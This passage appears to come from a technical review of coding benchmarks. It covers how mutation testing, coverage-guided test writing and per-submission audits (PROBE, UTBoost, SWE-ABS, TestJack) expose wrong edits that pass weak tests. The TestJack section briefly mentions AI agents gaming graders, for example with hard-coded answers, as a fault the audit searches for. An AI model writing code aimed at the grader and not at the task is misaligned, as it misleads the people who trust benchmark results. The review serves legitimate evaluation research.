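Whether a mutant counts as equivalent can also depend on what the request allows. A version of `top_n` that returns an empty list for negative `n` differs from the reference edit only on input that the request doesn't mention. Kiele and colleagues count a mutant as equivalent if it differs only on inputs that the task description rules out.

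### How PROBE plants edits and writes tests

PROBE applies mutation testing to SWE-bench Verified, then writes new tests to catch the wrong edits that the existing tests miss. *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first described the method, under the name STING. Several of the wrong edits described earlier come from the paper's final version, *Probe to Generate*. Yu and colleagues also plant wrong edits, as one part of a different method.

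PROBE works on one task at a time:

1. It selects the code to change, which is every function that the reference edit modifies. If the edit changes lines outside any function, it uses just those lines.
2. It applies 32 fixed operators, adapted from existing tools for Python. They include forcing a condition to be false, swapping `==` and `!=`, replacing a list's length with zero, reversing a loop and ignoring an error. PROBE tries each operator ten times where the code has a suitable place for it, and each attempt makes one change at a random place.
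3. It asks a language model, GPT-5-mini, for ten variants of the reference edit. The model sees the issue, the reference edit and the tests. Its instructions are to write something that resembles a developer's slightly wrong attempt and is likely to pass. It can change several lines together.
4. It filters the variants in three ways. The first filter removes duplicates and changes to comments, formatting or log messages. Then a language model removes variants that it judges equivalent to the reference edit. The last filter removes variants that alter other files, add separate blocks of changes or merely rename or move code.
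5. It runs the benchmark's tests on the remaining variants. The survivors are those that pass every test. PROBE ignores runs that time out or fail because of the test environment.
6. It gives the model the reference edit, a survivor and the existing tests, and asks for new tests that tell the two versions apart. The new tests may use only the program's public functions.
7. It keeps a new test only if the reference edit passes and at least one survivor fails.
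8. It rewrites the reference edit without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. It discards any new test that fails on a rewritten version. The model also reviews the tests and removes those it considers specific to the reference edit's implementation.

Suppose the benchmark for `top_n` has only T1 and T2, and the model plants near miss C. C passes both tests, so it survives. The model might then write T3, which uses a list with a repeated score. The reference edit passes T3 and C fails it. A version of the reference edit that stores the sorted list in a variable before taking the first `n` items also passes T3, so PROBE keeps the test. A test that searched the source code for the exact text of the reference edit would fail on that version.

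However, the rewrites cannot reveal every unfair test. Suppose the survivor is the version that returns an empty list for negative `n`, and the new test requires `[3,2,1]` with `n=-1` to give `[3,2]`. The survivor fails this test, but the reference edit happens to pass it. Every faithful rewrite of the reference edit also passes, so only the model's final review could remove the test.

### Which planted edits survived?

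In SWE-bench Verified, 385 of the 500 tasks (77%) had at least one survivor.

| | Fixed operators | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a survivor | 50 | 380 |
| Surviving variants | 209 | 1,915 |
| Survivors per affected task | 4.2 | 5.0 |

The operators added only five tasks in which all the model's variants had failed. The model wrote ten variants per task, or 5,000 in all, so at least 38% of them survived. The rate must be higher among those that reached the tests, because the filters had already removed some.

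The model's advantage comes partly from having read the tests. Kiele and colleagues measured this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. They asked models to plant one subtle bug in each correct solution, then checked whether the buggy code passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 87.8% of the problems when it could see the original tests, but only 12.2% when it couldn't. Without access to those tests, it mostly planted bugs that they caught.

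Over half of PROBE's survivors change a condition (52.2% of those from the operators and 54.3% of those from the model). Of the operators' 209 survivors, 55 force a condition to be false, and the tests still pass even though the code that depends on that condition never runs.

The model also made larger changes. About 17% of its surviving variants changed the definition of a function or class, and 12% changed how the program assigns values. Such changes often affect several statements at once, which the operators can't do.

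### Is the 77% figure too high?

Li and colleagues acknowledge that some equivalent variants may have got through the filters, but they contradict themselves about the effect. They first say that such variants "would overstate the prevalence of test gaps", then that they would make the analysis "more conservative".

Only the first description is right for the 77%. PROBE counts a task as weak if even one variant passes its tests, and an equivalent variant always passes the benchmark's tests. Leftover equivalents can therefore only raise the count. They don't inflate the later results in the same way, because no fair test can tell an equivalent variant from the reference edit.

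The filter meant to remove equivalent mutants may also be unreliable. It uses a prompt from a study by Tian and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite as evidence that language models can recognise such mutants. But that study's good results came from models trained on labelled examples, not from prompting.

| Method | Average recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| UniXCoder, trained on labelled examples | 81.8% | 86.6% |
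| GPT-3.5-Turbo, prompt only | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4, prompt only | 53.8% | 53.6% |

Average recall is the mean of two shares, the share of equivalent mutants that the model labels correctly and the share of non-equivalent mutants that it labels correctly. A program that always gave the same answer would score 50%, only slightly below GPT-4's score. The F1 score combines recall with how often each label is correct when the model uses it. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extended the study to C and three newer models, and prompting again did worse than training. Neither study tested GPT-5-mini, which may do much better than GPT-4.

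The new tests give a firmer figure, because a survivor that fails a test the reference edit passes is not equivalent to that edit. PROBE produced 1,316 candidate tests across 236 tasks and kept 1,014 of them, across 211 tasks. So at least 42% of the benchmark's tasks have a survivor that behaves differently from the reference edit.

In the other 174 tasks with survivors, PROBE ended up with no test that separates any survivor from the reference edit. Some of those survivors may be equivalent to the reference edit. Others may be wrong in a way the model failed to test, or may differ only in details that the request leaves open.

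Kiele and colleagues provide the best evidence on what such unexplained survivors usually are. Besides HumanEval, they planted bugs in 378 problems from MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. Across both sets, 508 of the bugs that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote with the tests in view passed the original tests. The larger test sets caught 443 of these, and one of the researchers read the remaining 65:

- 49 were real bugs that even the larger test sets missed. In one problem, which asks how often a short string occurs in a longer one, no test used an empty string.
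- 9 were equivalent.
- 7 were ambiguous. For example, one problem asks for three dictionaries to be merged but doesn't say which value to keep when they share a key.

Only about 2% of the 508 survivors were equivalent. If equivalent edits were as rare among PROBE's unexplained survivors, the true share of tasks with a gap would be closer to 77% than to 42%.

But the comparison favors PROBE, because HumanEval and MBPP contain short functions with fairly precise descriptions, while SWE-bench issues leave many details unspecified. The results also depend on the model. The larger test sets confirmed 87% of Gemini's survivors but only 54% of those from GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and smaller model. They confirmed 46% of the survivors from mutmut, a tool that applies fixed rules, and nobody read the rest to see how many were equivalent.

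The 77% also depends on how hard the researchers tried. When Kiele and colleagues told Gemini how an attempt had failed and let it try up to two more times, its success rate on HumanEval rose from 87.8% to 98.2%. Using a stronger model or more than ten variants per task would probably yield survivors for more SWE-bench Verified tasks too, even with the same tests.

The 77% is an estimate of how often a model that has read the tests can write a wrong edit that passes them. It doesn't measure the share of wrong edits that pass when AI systems try to solve the tasks, because those systems don't see the hidden tests and aren't looking for gaps in them.

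### What happened to the leading agents?

Li and colleagues next ran the new tests on submissions from ten leading agents on the January 2026 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. They counted a submission as rejected if it had passed the original tests but failed at least one new test.

The new tests rejected 329 of the ten agents' roughly 3,850 passing submissions, or about 8.5%, with between 21 and 45 rejected per agent. Resolve rates fell by an average of 6.6 percentage points. The smallest drop was 4.2 points, from 79.2% to 75.0%, for two agents running Claude 4.5 Opus. The largest was 9.0 points, from 75.2% to 66.2%, for TRAE.

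Tests written from the language model's variants caught 317 of the 329 submissions that PROBE rejected. Tests written from the operators' variants caught only 12 that the first set missed. (The paper says the operators added 3 to 6 unique rejections per agent, but by its counts they added at most two.) Some wrong submissions probably still pass, since an earlier tool, UTBoost, rejected 129 of the same agents' submissions and PROBE rejected only 14 of those.

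Language models give different answers on different runs, so Li and colleagues repeated the test writing and regrading. The table shows all three runs:

| Run | Tests kept | Tasks with new tests | Average fall in resolve rate | Submissions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,014 | 211 | 6.58 points | 329 |
| 2 | 1,042 | 214 | 7.06 points | 353 |
| 3 | 973 | 203 | 6.24 points | 312 |

The totals are stable, but they don't show whether each run rejected the same submissions. All three runs used GPT-5-mini, so a different model could give a different average.

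Two of the researchers also checked a random 66 of the 329 rejections by hand. They report that all 66 submissions were invalid, although they mention one ambiguous rejection elsewhere in the paper. Even if that rejection was a mistake, the sample suggests that at most about 8% of the rejections, or 27, were unfair by the checkers' standard.

That standard may be too favourable to the new tests. Wang and colleagues couldn't decide whether 51 of the 77 submissions in their sample were wrong. PROBE's filters should remove some doubtful cases, but surprisingly, almost none remained.

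One rejection that Li and colleagues present as valid is in scikit-learn-14496, where the request doesn't specify whether to round or truncate. The people checking the method had also designed it. Outsiders who hadn't seen the reference edit might have been less certain.

### Do planted errors resemble the ones AI systems make?

The 329 rejections show that planted edits can lead to tests that catch real mistakes. They don't show that the planted and real mistakes are alike, because a test written for one fault often catches another. For example, T3 kills C because C drops repeated scores, but T3 would also catch a version of `top_n` that returned one score too few.

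Some real mistakes can't appear among PROBE's variants because the last filter removes any variant that changes another file or adds a separate block of changes. PROBE therefore never plants errors like those in EDIT-Bench, where several models added a requested method but deleted an existing one. Eight of the 22 submissions that Wang and colleagues judged wrong had a fault in a change with no counterpart in the reference edit.

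A model that sees the tests may also plant less natural edits. If those tests use only one setting, the model can break every other setting, which an AI system trying to solve the task has no reason to do. However, Kiele and colleagues found that bugs planted with the tests in view were about as easy to catch as bugs planted without them. In both cases, the typical planted bug that passed the original tests failed roughly 10% to 30% of the larger set.

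There are ways to measure the resemblance. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) compares mutants with real bugs by looking at which tests fail on each. One of its measures is the Ochiai coefficient:

*similarity = tests that fail on both ÷ √(tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the real bug)*

The similarity is 1 if the near miss and the submission fail exactly the same tests, and 0 if they have no failed test in common. Suppose an AI system submits `sorted(set(scores))[-n:]` as its version of `top_n`, which drops repeated scores and returns the lowest first. It fails T1, T2 and T3. Near miss B fails T1 and T2, so its similarity to the submission is 2/√(2 × 3), or about 0.82. The similarity is about 0.58 for C, which fails only T3, and 0 for A.

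The measure doesn't work for a submission that passes every test, because the denominator is then zero. To compare planted edits with false passes, researchers would first need stronger tests than the benchmark's own.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) examined whether test suites with high mutation scores find more real bugs, using suites written by 11 language models. It found that mutation scores can be informative, even after allowing for the number of tests, if the starting code is free of bugs and the tests are meant to catch faults that later changes introduce.

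A benchmark meets the first condition only if its reference edit is right. In sympy-23262, for example, the reference edit writes an empty tuple as the invalid `(,)`. A mutant that wrote `()` instead would be better than the reference edit, but PROBE would treat it as wrong, and a test that killed it would fail code that fixed the bug.

Using real submissions instead of planted edits avoids the question of resemblance, but somebody then has to determine which submissions are wrong. Lu and colleagues used each benchmark's official tests to label them. To reduce the risk of wrong labels, they started with 1,144 tasks and had a language model identify those with weak or unfair official tests for exclusion. Planted edits don't depend on the official tests for their labels, but they can also be mislabeled, as equivalent mutants show.

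## Does covering more of the changed code catch more wrong edits?

One way to strengthen a test suite is to measure its coverage and write tests for the lines it misses, which takes less effort than planting wrong edits. In the experiments so far, these tests have caught a few more wrong edits, but fewer than tests aimed at particular mistakes.

### Eighty times more tests for HumanEval

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to strengthen a benchmark by adding tests. A system called EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per problem in HumanEval, the set of short Python problems, from 9.6 to 764.1.

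EvalPlus starts with about 30 inputs that ChatGPT writes after seeing the reference solution. A program then makes about 1,000 more by making small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The reference solution supplies the expected output for each input. For 83 of the problems, the team also wrote rules that filter out invalid inputs.

The new tests lowered the scores of nearly all 26 models. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. The largest relative fall was 19.3% when models were scored on one randomly sampled answer per problem, and 28.9% when they had 100 answers and only one had to pass. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT overtook it, one by only two problems.

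In one problem, a function must return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's function sorted them but then converted the result to a set, which doesn't keep its items in order. The original tests ran the faulty line and checked its result, but only on inputs where the order happened to come out right. When both lists are `[6,8,1]`, the order is wrong.

Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One, a function that checks dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. The team rewrote the reference solutions before using them to generate expected outputs for the new tests, which would otherwise have required the same mistakes.

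### How a line can run without being checked

Here is a two-line test of `top_n`, the function that should return the `n` highest scores, highest first:

```python
result = top_n([1, 3, 2], 2)
assert len(result) == 2
```

The first line runs all of `top_n`, so coverage is 100%. But the second line checks only how many scores came back, so the unchanged code and all three near misses pass. Changing the second line to `assert result == [3, 2]` gives T2, which catches the unchanged code and near miss B (lowest first) with no change in coverage. Catching near miss C (drops repeats) requires a different input, as in T3.

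In 2011, David Schuler and Andreas Zeller proposed a stricter measure called checked coverage, which counts a line only if it runs and influences a value that an assertion examines. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) reports that about 24% of the statements that ran in their experiments had no such influence. However, a line can influence an assertion and still contain a fault that the assertion can't detect. In the two-line test above, the body of `top_n` would count as checked because it influences `len(result)`.

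In *Covered Is Not Checked*, Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) directly measured how often tests detect a changed condition in 11 open-source Java projects. For each true or false outcome that the tests had produced, the researchers forced the condition the other way and reran the tests that reached it. No test failed for 18% of these outcomes. In a sample of 22 undetected changes, about a third were harmless because the program's results stayed the same, while half needed a new test input, rather than a stricter assertion, to be caught.

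### Choosing tests by coverage or by the errors they catch

Running 764 tests per problem is slow, so Liu and colleagues looked for a smaller set that would work almost as well. They built four, each keeping the original tests and adding as few others as possible. The first had to cover the same branches as the full set, the second had to kill the same mutants of the reference solution, and the third had to reject the same wrong answers from other models. The fourth had to do all three.

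| Tests | Number per problem | GPT-4 score | ChatGPT score | StarCoder score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% | 34.1% |
| Same branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 71.3% | 32.9% |
| Same mutants killed | 11.4 | 82.9% | 69.5% | 32.9% |
| Same wrong answers rejected | about 14 | 78.7% | 65.2% | 29.3% |
| All three | about 16 | 78.0% | 65.2% | 29.3% |
| Full set | 764.1 | 76.2% | 63.4% | 29.3% |

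The full set of tests lowers GPT-4's score by 12.2 points. A set chosen to match its branch coverage lowers the score by only 2.4 points, one chosen to kill the same mutants by 5.5, and one chosen to reject the same wrong answers by 9.7. The coverage and mutant sets are almost the same size, so the number of tests doesn't explain the difference between their results.

For the weaker models, coverage and mutants worked about equally well, as StarCoder's scores show. Stronger models may make subtler mistakes that appear only on particular inputs. Wrong answers from other models worked best for both weak and strong models, presumably because different models tend to fail on the same inputs.

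### UTBoost asks a model for more tests

HumanEval's functions take simple values such as numbers and lists, so a program can generate hundreds of inputs for them. But tests for a large software project often have to create objects or set up files first. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a language model, GPT-4o, to write additional tests for SWE-bench.

UTBoost gives the model the issue, the developers' tests and an outline of the project. The model picks the files where new tests belong, then the functions or classes within them, then the lines, and then writes the tests. It makes 61 attempts per task, most of them with high randomness to get varied tests. UTBoost runs the new tests on the reference edit and on submissions that passed the original tests. If a submission behaves differently from the reference edit, two of the researchers decide whether the original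 tests were too weak.

One task was to make `PolyFit`, a function in the plotting library seaborn that fits a curve to data points, handle missing values. In the developers' test, x and y values are missing from the same rows. One submission drops missing x values and missing y values separately, then raises an error if the numbers of remaining x and y values differ. It passes the developers' test but fails a new one in which only an x value is missing.

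The new test reaches the line that raises the error in the submission, and the old test didn't. The old test already ran the reference edit's only statement, so coverage tools would have found this gap only if somebody had measured the submission.

Yu and colleagues applied UTBoost to SWE-bench Verified and to SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench. They found 36 different tasks with weak tests, and some of these tasks belong to both subsets.

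| | Verified | Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with weak tests | 26 of 500 | 23 of 300 |
| Passing submissions for those tasks | 584 | 599 |
| Submissions that fail the new tests | 92 | 170 |
| Submissions that passed because of misread test logs | 79 | 64 |
| Total without double counting | 169 | 176 |

The figures in the last row add up to the 345 wrongly accepted submissions in the paper's abstract, but weak tests didn't cause all of them. SWE-bench's grading program reads the results from a log, and it sometimes recorded part of a test's description as the test's name, such as "Regression for #9362" in one Django task. Nearly half of the wrongly accepted submissions for SWE-bench Verified were found by correcting such errors.

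UTBoost can examine only tasks that at least one AI system has solved, because it needs a passing submission to compare with the reference edit. It also relies on the model to infer which behaviour the existing tests miss.

### How SWE-ABS covers the lines around an edit

Boxi Yu, who led the UTBoost study, also led SWE-ABS, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. SWE-ABS gives its model, GPT-5, more guidance than UTBoost does. The first stage shows the model which lines the tests don't cover, and the second shows it wrong edits that pass the tests.

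The first stage has four steps:

1. The model reads the issue, the reference edit and the developers' tests, then writes more tests, especially for unusual cases. It adjusts them until the reference edit passes.
2. It looks for tests that depend on details of the reference edit and loosens them.
3. A program finds the lines of code related to the edit.
4. The program measures which of those lines the tests run, and the model writes tests to reach the others.

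The second step is needed in tasks such as one from the astronomy library Astropy, which asked for a correction to a misleading error message about missing columns. The model first wrote a test that required the message to have an exact wording. The loosened test checked only that the message contained the column names and a few key words such as "expected" and "found".

The third step uses program slicing, which picks out the lines that can affect a chosen line or that it can affect. Suppose an edit changes the line marked 3 in this function:

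```python
def average_top(scores, n, title):
    heading = title.upper()            # 1
    count = min(n, len(scores))        # 2
    best = top_n(scores, count)        # 3: changed
    if not best:                       # 4
        return heading, None           # 5
    return heading, sum(best) / count  # 6
```

Line 2 belongs to the slice because it sets `count`, which line 3 uses. Going forward, lines 4 and 6 use `best`, and line 4 decides whether line 5 runs. Line 1 is not in the slice because the heading neither affects `best` nor depends on it. SWE-ABS then calculates

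*coverage = related lines that the tests run ÷ all related lines.*

If no test produces an empty `best`, the tests never reach line 5 and coverage is 4/5. The model would be told to add a test that reaches line 5, such as one with an empty list of scores.

SWE-ABS looks for related lines only in the function or class that contains the edit, because analysing the whole program would take too long. It can therefore miss code elsewhere that calls the edited function and relies on its old behaviour.

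### How SWE-ABS plants wrong edits and repairs tests

Another Astropy task was to make the reader for a data format ignore letter case. In this format, the word `NO` marks a missing value.

```python
# Reference edit
if v.upper() == "NO":

# Planted wrong edit
if v == "NO" or v == "no":
```

The developers' tests use only `NO` and `no`, so both versions pass. Any test that reads a value runs this line, but only a test with an input such as `No` exposes the mistake.

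The second stage of SWE-ABS uses mutation testing to find such gaps. The model writes up to two subtly wrong edits (mutants) per task, which must pass the developers' tests. Three language models then vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference edit. SWE-ABS discards the irrelevant mutants and runs the tests from the first stage on the rest.

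Let *P* be the relevant mutants and *T* the tests from the first stage. The misjudged mutants fall into two sets:

*wrongly rejected = {p in P : p is equivalent to the reference edit and fails T}*

*wrongly accepted = {p in P : p is not equivalent to the reference edit and passes T}*

For each wrongly accepted mutant, the model writes a test that the mutant fails and the reference edit passes. For each wrongly rejected mutant, it loosens the tests that rejected it. The final suite contains the new tests, the loosened tests and the remaining tests from the first stage.

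Yu and colleagues checked the votes on 100 mutants by hand and agreed with 98 of the votes on whether the mutant was equivalent. This is weaker evidence that the votes are reliable if few of the mutants were equivalent. If only two were, a judge that always answered "not equivalent" would also score 98%.

The loosening step probably gets few mutants that could reveal an overly strict test. The model is told not to rewrite the reference edit in another correct way, so equivalent mutants arise only by accident. In the paper's Matplotlib example, the model described a change in behaviour but only left out a comment. Such a mutant runs the same code as the reference edit, so it can't show that a test is too strict. Deliberately rewriting the reference edit, as PROBE does, gives a better chance of finding overly strict tests.

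### What SWE-ABS found, and what each stage added

Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 SWE-bench Verified submissions that had passed the original tests. The submissions came from the top 30 systems on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. Of these submissions, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new tests. The failures occurred in 251 of the 500 tasks, and the paper calls those 251 tasks "strengthened". The score of the top system, TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and the average fall was 14.56 percentage points.

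Lower scores alone don't show that the tests are better. Wu and colleagues point out that adding tests can't raise the number of passing submissions in a fixed set, whether or not the new tests are fair. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and corrected those for 53 tasks because they were too strict. If those 53 tasks keep their original tests, the new tests for the other tasks reject 1,683 submissions (15.2%) and affect 206 tasks.

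They also measured the effect of each stage:

| Tests | Tasks strengthened | Average fall in resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tests from the model | 190 | 10.34 points |
| With tests for missed lines | 198 | 11.30 points |
| With tests based on planted edits | 251 | 14.56 points |

Covering the missed lines added 8 tasks and 0.96 points, while planting wrong edits added 53 tasks and 3.26 points. (The paper's text gives the second gain as 44 tasks and 3.21 points, but Yu and colleagues confirm the 53 in their conference slides.) Before either step, just asking GPT-5 for more tests had produced about 70% of the final fall in scores.

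The experiment doesn't prove that coverage matters so little in general. The initial tests may already have run most of the related lines, leaving few for the coverage step to add. Yu and colleagues also added the steps in only one order, so some of the mistakes caught by the coverage step might have been caught anyway once the model had planted wrong edits. The table also doesn't separate fair rejections from unfair ones. Still, the result agrees with those for GPT-4 on HumanEval, where coverage also helped less than mutants did.

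### Do harder tasks have stronger tests?

Yu and colleagues also tried SWE-ABS on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks from projects in four programming languages. The best system had solved 45.89% of the benchmark. In a sample of 150 tasks, the new tests rejected at least one submission that had passed the original tests on 97 tasks (64.7%), compared with 50.2% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The average resolve rate on the sample fell by 16.46 percentage points.

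The two percentages aren't directly comparable. The SWE-bench Pro sample includes only tasks that at least one system had solved, while the SWE-bench Verified figure counts every task, including any that no system had solved and so had no submission to reject. This difference would tend to raise the percentage for SWE-bench Pro, but only 13 systems had submitted edits for it, so the new tests had fewer chances to find a wrong one. The results don't establish that SWE-bench Pro has weaker tests, but they aren't evidence that its tests are stronger either.

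The share also varied by language, from 49 of 65 Python tasks (75%) to 2 of 11 TypeScript tasks (18%). Eleven tasks are too few to say much about TypeScript.

### What stronger tests cost

SWE-ABS costs more per task than UTBoost but strengthens many more tasks:

| | UTBoost | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 12.3 minutes | 18.5 minutes |
| Cost per task | $1.60 | $2.50 |
| Cost for 500 tasks | $800 | $1,250 |
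| Tasks strengthened | 10 | 251 |
| Cost per strengthened task | $80.00 | $4.98 |

The count of 10 for UTBoost comes from running its tests on the same 11,041 submissions. The original UTBoost study used earlier submissions and found 26 tasks with weak tests in SWE-bench Verified. Using that count would lower its cost to about $31 per task. UTBoost also used an older model, so the difference doesn't come only from the method. Neither price includes the time people spent checking the tests.

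A cheaper model might do nearly as well. Yu and colleagues repeated the process on 50 tasks with the open model GLM-4.7, which strengthened 31 of them, the same number as GPT-5. GLM-4.7's tests lowered the resolve rate by 15.93 points, compared with 19.40 for GPT-5's.

### How well do coding agents write tests?

UTBoost and SWE-ABS both depend on a language model to write good tests. In October 2026, *TestSuiteBench* measured how well current models write tests for whole programs. For each of 165 command-line applications, an AI agent receives a detailed description of what the application should do, but not its code, and has to write a complete test suite. The benchmark then runs the suite on mutants of the application (74 on average), each of which breaks one requirement.

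| Model | Mutants killed | Tests that the correct program passes | Reference tests passed by the model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

For the last column, the models wrote the applications from the same descriptions. The stronger models' programs passed around nine in ten of the reference tests, so these models had mostly interpreted the descriptions correctly. The tests they wrote were also mostly valid, but those tests missed many of the faults.

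Unclear descriptions don't seem to be the main cause. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the correct program while writing its tests, the share of valid tests rose to 98.4%, but the share of mutants killed rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting tested to the highest helped more, increasing its score from 31.3% to 46.5%.

Agents missed some faults because they didn't try the combination of inputs that reveals them. The code-search program ast-grep can search several files at once, and one mutant ignores the second file. Claude Opus 5 caught it with a test that used two files, but GPT-5.6 Sol missed it because it tested only one. In other cases, the agent used the right feature but hardly checked the result. For example, ast-grep can also print a setup script for the Elvish command shell, and one mutant prints the script for a different shell.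 Claude's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, much like the test that counted the scores from `top_n`.

Combining test suites from different models doesn't close the gap. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash together killed 59% of the mutants, compared with 54% for Claude alone. But these mutants are unusually hard to catch, since 73% of them are each killed by only one reference test, out of 679 for a typical application. The agents would probably catch a larger share of ordinary bugs. SWE-ABS also gives its model an easier task, because it provides the reference edit and requires tests for only one change.

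Tests for single changes can also reject many correct edits. Lu and colleagues ran agents' tests on real submissions and found that Claude Opus 5's suites rejected 85.91% of the wrong edits but accepted only 66.76% of the correct ones. Training can improve both figures. Lu and colleagues trained a smaller model on examples of test writing, selected either because the tests failed before the change and passed after it, or because they separated correct submissions from wrong ones. With the same amount of training data, the second selection method raised the share of wrong edits rejected from 59.00% to 64.37% and the share of correct edits accepted from 43.98% to 50.27%.

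## Can an edit be judged by more than a fixed set of tests?

Benchmark authors usually finish their tests before they see any submissions, so the tests can catch only mistakes that someone foresaw and others that happen to change the same results. Adding more tests in advance, as SWE-ABS does, catches more mistakes but has the same limitation. Researchers have tried to get around it by writing new tests after reading each submission, or by asking whether the project's maintainers would accept the change.

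Yao and colleagues take the first approach with TestJack, a system they described in October 2026. They argue that fixed tests are a bad match for AI agents, which adapt to feedback. Since agents can't see the hidden tests while they work, this argument applies mainly to habits learned in training. A simpler argument, which doesn't depend on agents gaming the tests, is that every submission has its own code that can go wrong in its own ways, and nobody can plan a test for a helper function that doesn't exist yet.

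### Witness tests

TestJack relies on a relationship between three sets of behaviour:

*tested ⊆ requested ⊆ exhibited by the reference edit*

The symbol ⊆ means that the set on its right contains everything in the set on its left. The benchmark's tests check only part of what the request requires. The reference edit does everything required, and it also makes some incidental choices that the request left open. For `top_n`, with a benchmark that has only T1 and T2, the sets look like this:

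| What the reference edit does | Tested? | Requested? |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the highest scores first | yes | yes |
| Keeps repeated scores | no | yes |
| Leaves the input list unchanged | no | yes |
| Returns `[3,2]` for `[3,2,1]` with `n=-1` | no | no |

A submission that passes the benchmark can still be wrong about the second and third rows. To prove that it is, TestJack looks for a witness test, which must meet three conditions:

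1. It checks something that the request requires.
2. The reference edit passes it.
3. The submission fails it.

T3, which uses a list with a repeated score, is a witness test against near miss C. The test with `n=-1` doesn't count as one against the `heapq.nlargest` version, because the request doesn't cover negative numbers. PatchDiff requires only a difference in behaviour, so people had to sort its results by hand.

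The second condition guards against wrong expected answers, which an AI system may produce when it writes tests from the request alone. Running a test on the reference edit will usually reveal such an error. But if the reference edit contains a mistake, as in sympy-23262, the check will be wrong in the same way.

### How the audit works

An agent running GPT-5.5 audits one submission at a time, inside the benchmark's own test environment:

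1. It builds three copies of the repository, one with the submission, one with the reference edit and one with neither.
2. It splits the request into separate requirements. For each one, it notes whether the benchmark tests it and whether the submission meets it.
3. It searches the submission for likely faults. It looks for code that the benchmark's tests never run and for signs of code written for the grader, such as hard-coded answers. It also uses mutation testing to find behaviour that the tests don't check.
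4. It writes a test for each suspected fault. The test has to fail on the copy with the submission and pass on the copy with the reference edit.
5. A second agent labels each new test valid, questionable or invalid. It treats the request as the only authority on what the program should do, and its instructions forbid it to infer requirements from the reference edit. It should reject a test that demands an exact error message, for example, unless the request or the project's public documentation specifies one.

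TestJack refutes a submission that fails at least one valid test. Anyone can rerun that test, so the verdict is easier to check than a language model's assessment of the code.

The copy with neither edit shows which of the benchmark's tests pass without any fix. The audit agent discounts those tests because it concludes that they verify nothing about the submission, but pass-to-pass tests such as T3 and T4 can still catch edits that break working code. This mistake probably does little harm here, since an agent that trusts the existing tests less will search harder.

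### What TestJack found

Yao and colleagues audited every passing submission in a collection of 8,862 attempts at tasks from five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Refuted | Share refuted | Resolve rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
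| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| **Total** | **4,487** | **1,545** | **34.4%** | **50.6% → 33.2%** |

The total depends heavily on DeepSWE, which accounts for 80% of the refutations. In the other four benchmarks together, TestJack refuted 305 of 1,639 passing submissions, or 18.6%. The highest share, for SWE-Marathon, comes from attempts at two tasks. The audit covers only submissions that passed the benchmark's tests, so it can lower a resolve rate but can't raise one by crediting correct edits that the tests rejected.

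DeepSWE's result is surprising because the benchmark was designed to avoid weak tests. It uses 113 newly written tasks for 91 projects in five programming languages, rather than tasks taken from pull requests. Its tests are also handwritten and meant to accept any implementation that does what the request asks. But the requests are for whole features with many requirements, so each submission has more chances to get an untested detail wrong.

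Some of the gap between DeepSWE and the two SWE-bench benchmarks could be due to the models rather than the tests, though. The DeepSWE submissions come from several companies' models, while all the submissions for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro come from GPT-5.6-sol, with two attempts per task.

### Auditing a sample and reusing the tests

A full audit is expensive because the agent has to build and run the software repeatedly for every submission. The published savings imply that auditing the 2,931 passing submissions to DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon cost about $26,000, or $9 each. Yao and colleagues therefore also built a cheaper version, which works on all the submissions for a task together:

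1. An agent compares the request with the benchmark's tests and writes tests for requirements they miss. TestJack keeps the tests that the reference edit passes and refutes every submission that fails one.
2. It picks one of the remaining submissions at random and audits it in full.
3. If the audit produces witness tests, TestJack runs them on all the remaining submissions and refutes those that fail. Otherwise it marks the audited submission as clean.
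4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to three times per task.

(The paper says that the agent in step 1 can read the reference edit, but the instructions printed in its appendix say that it can't.)

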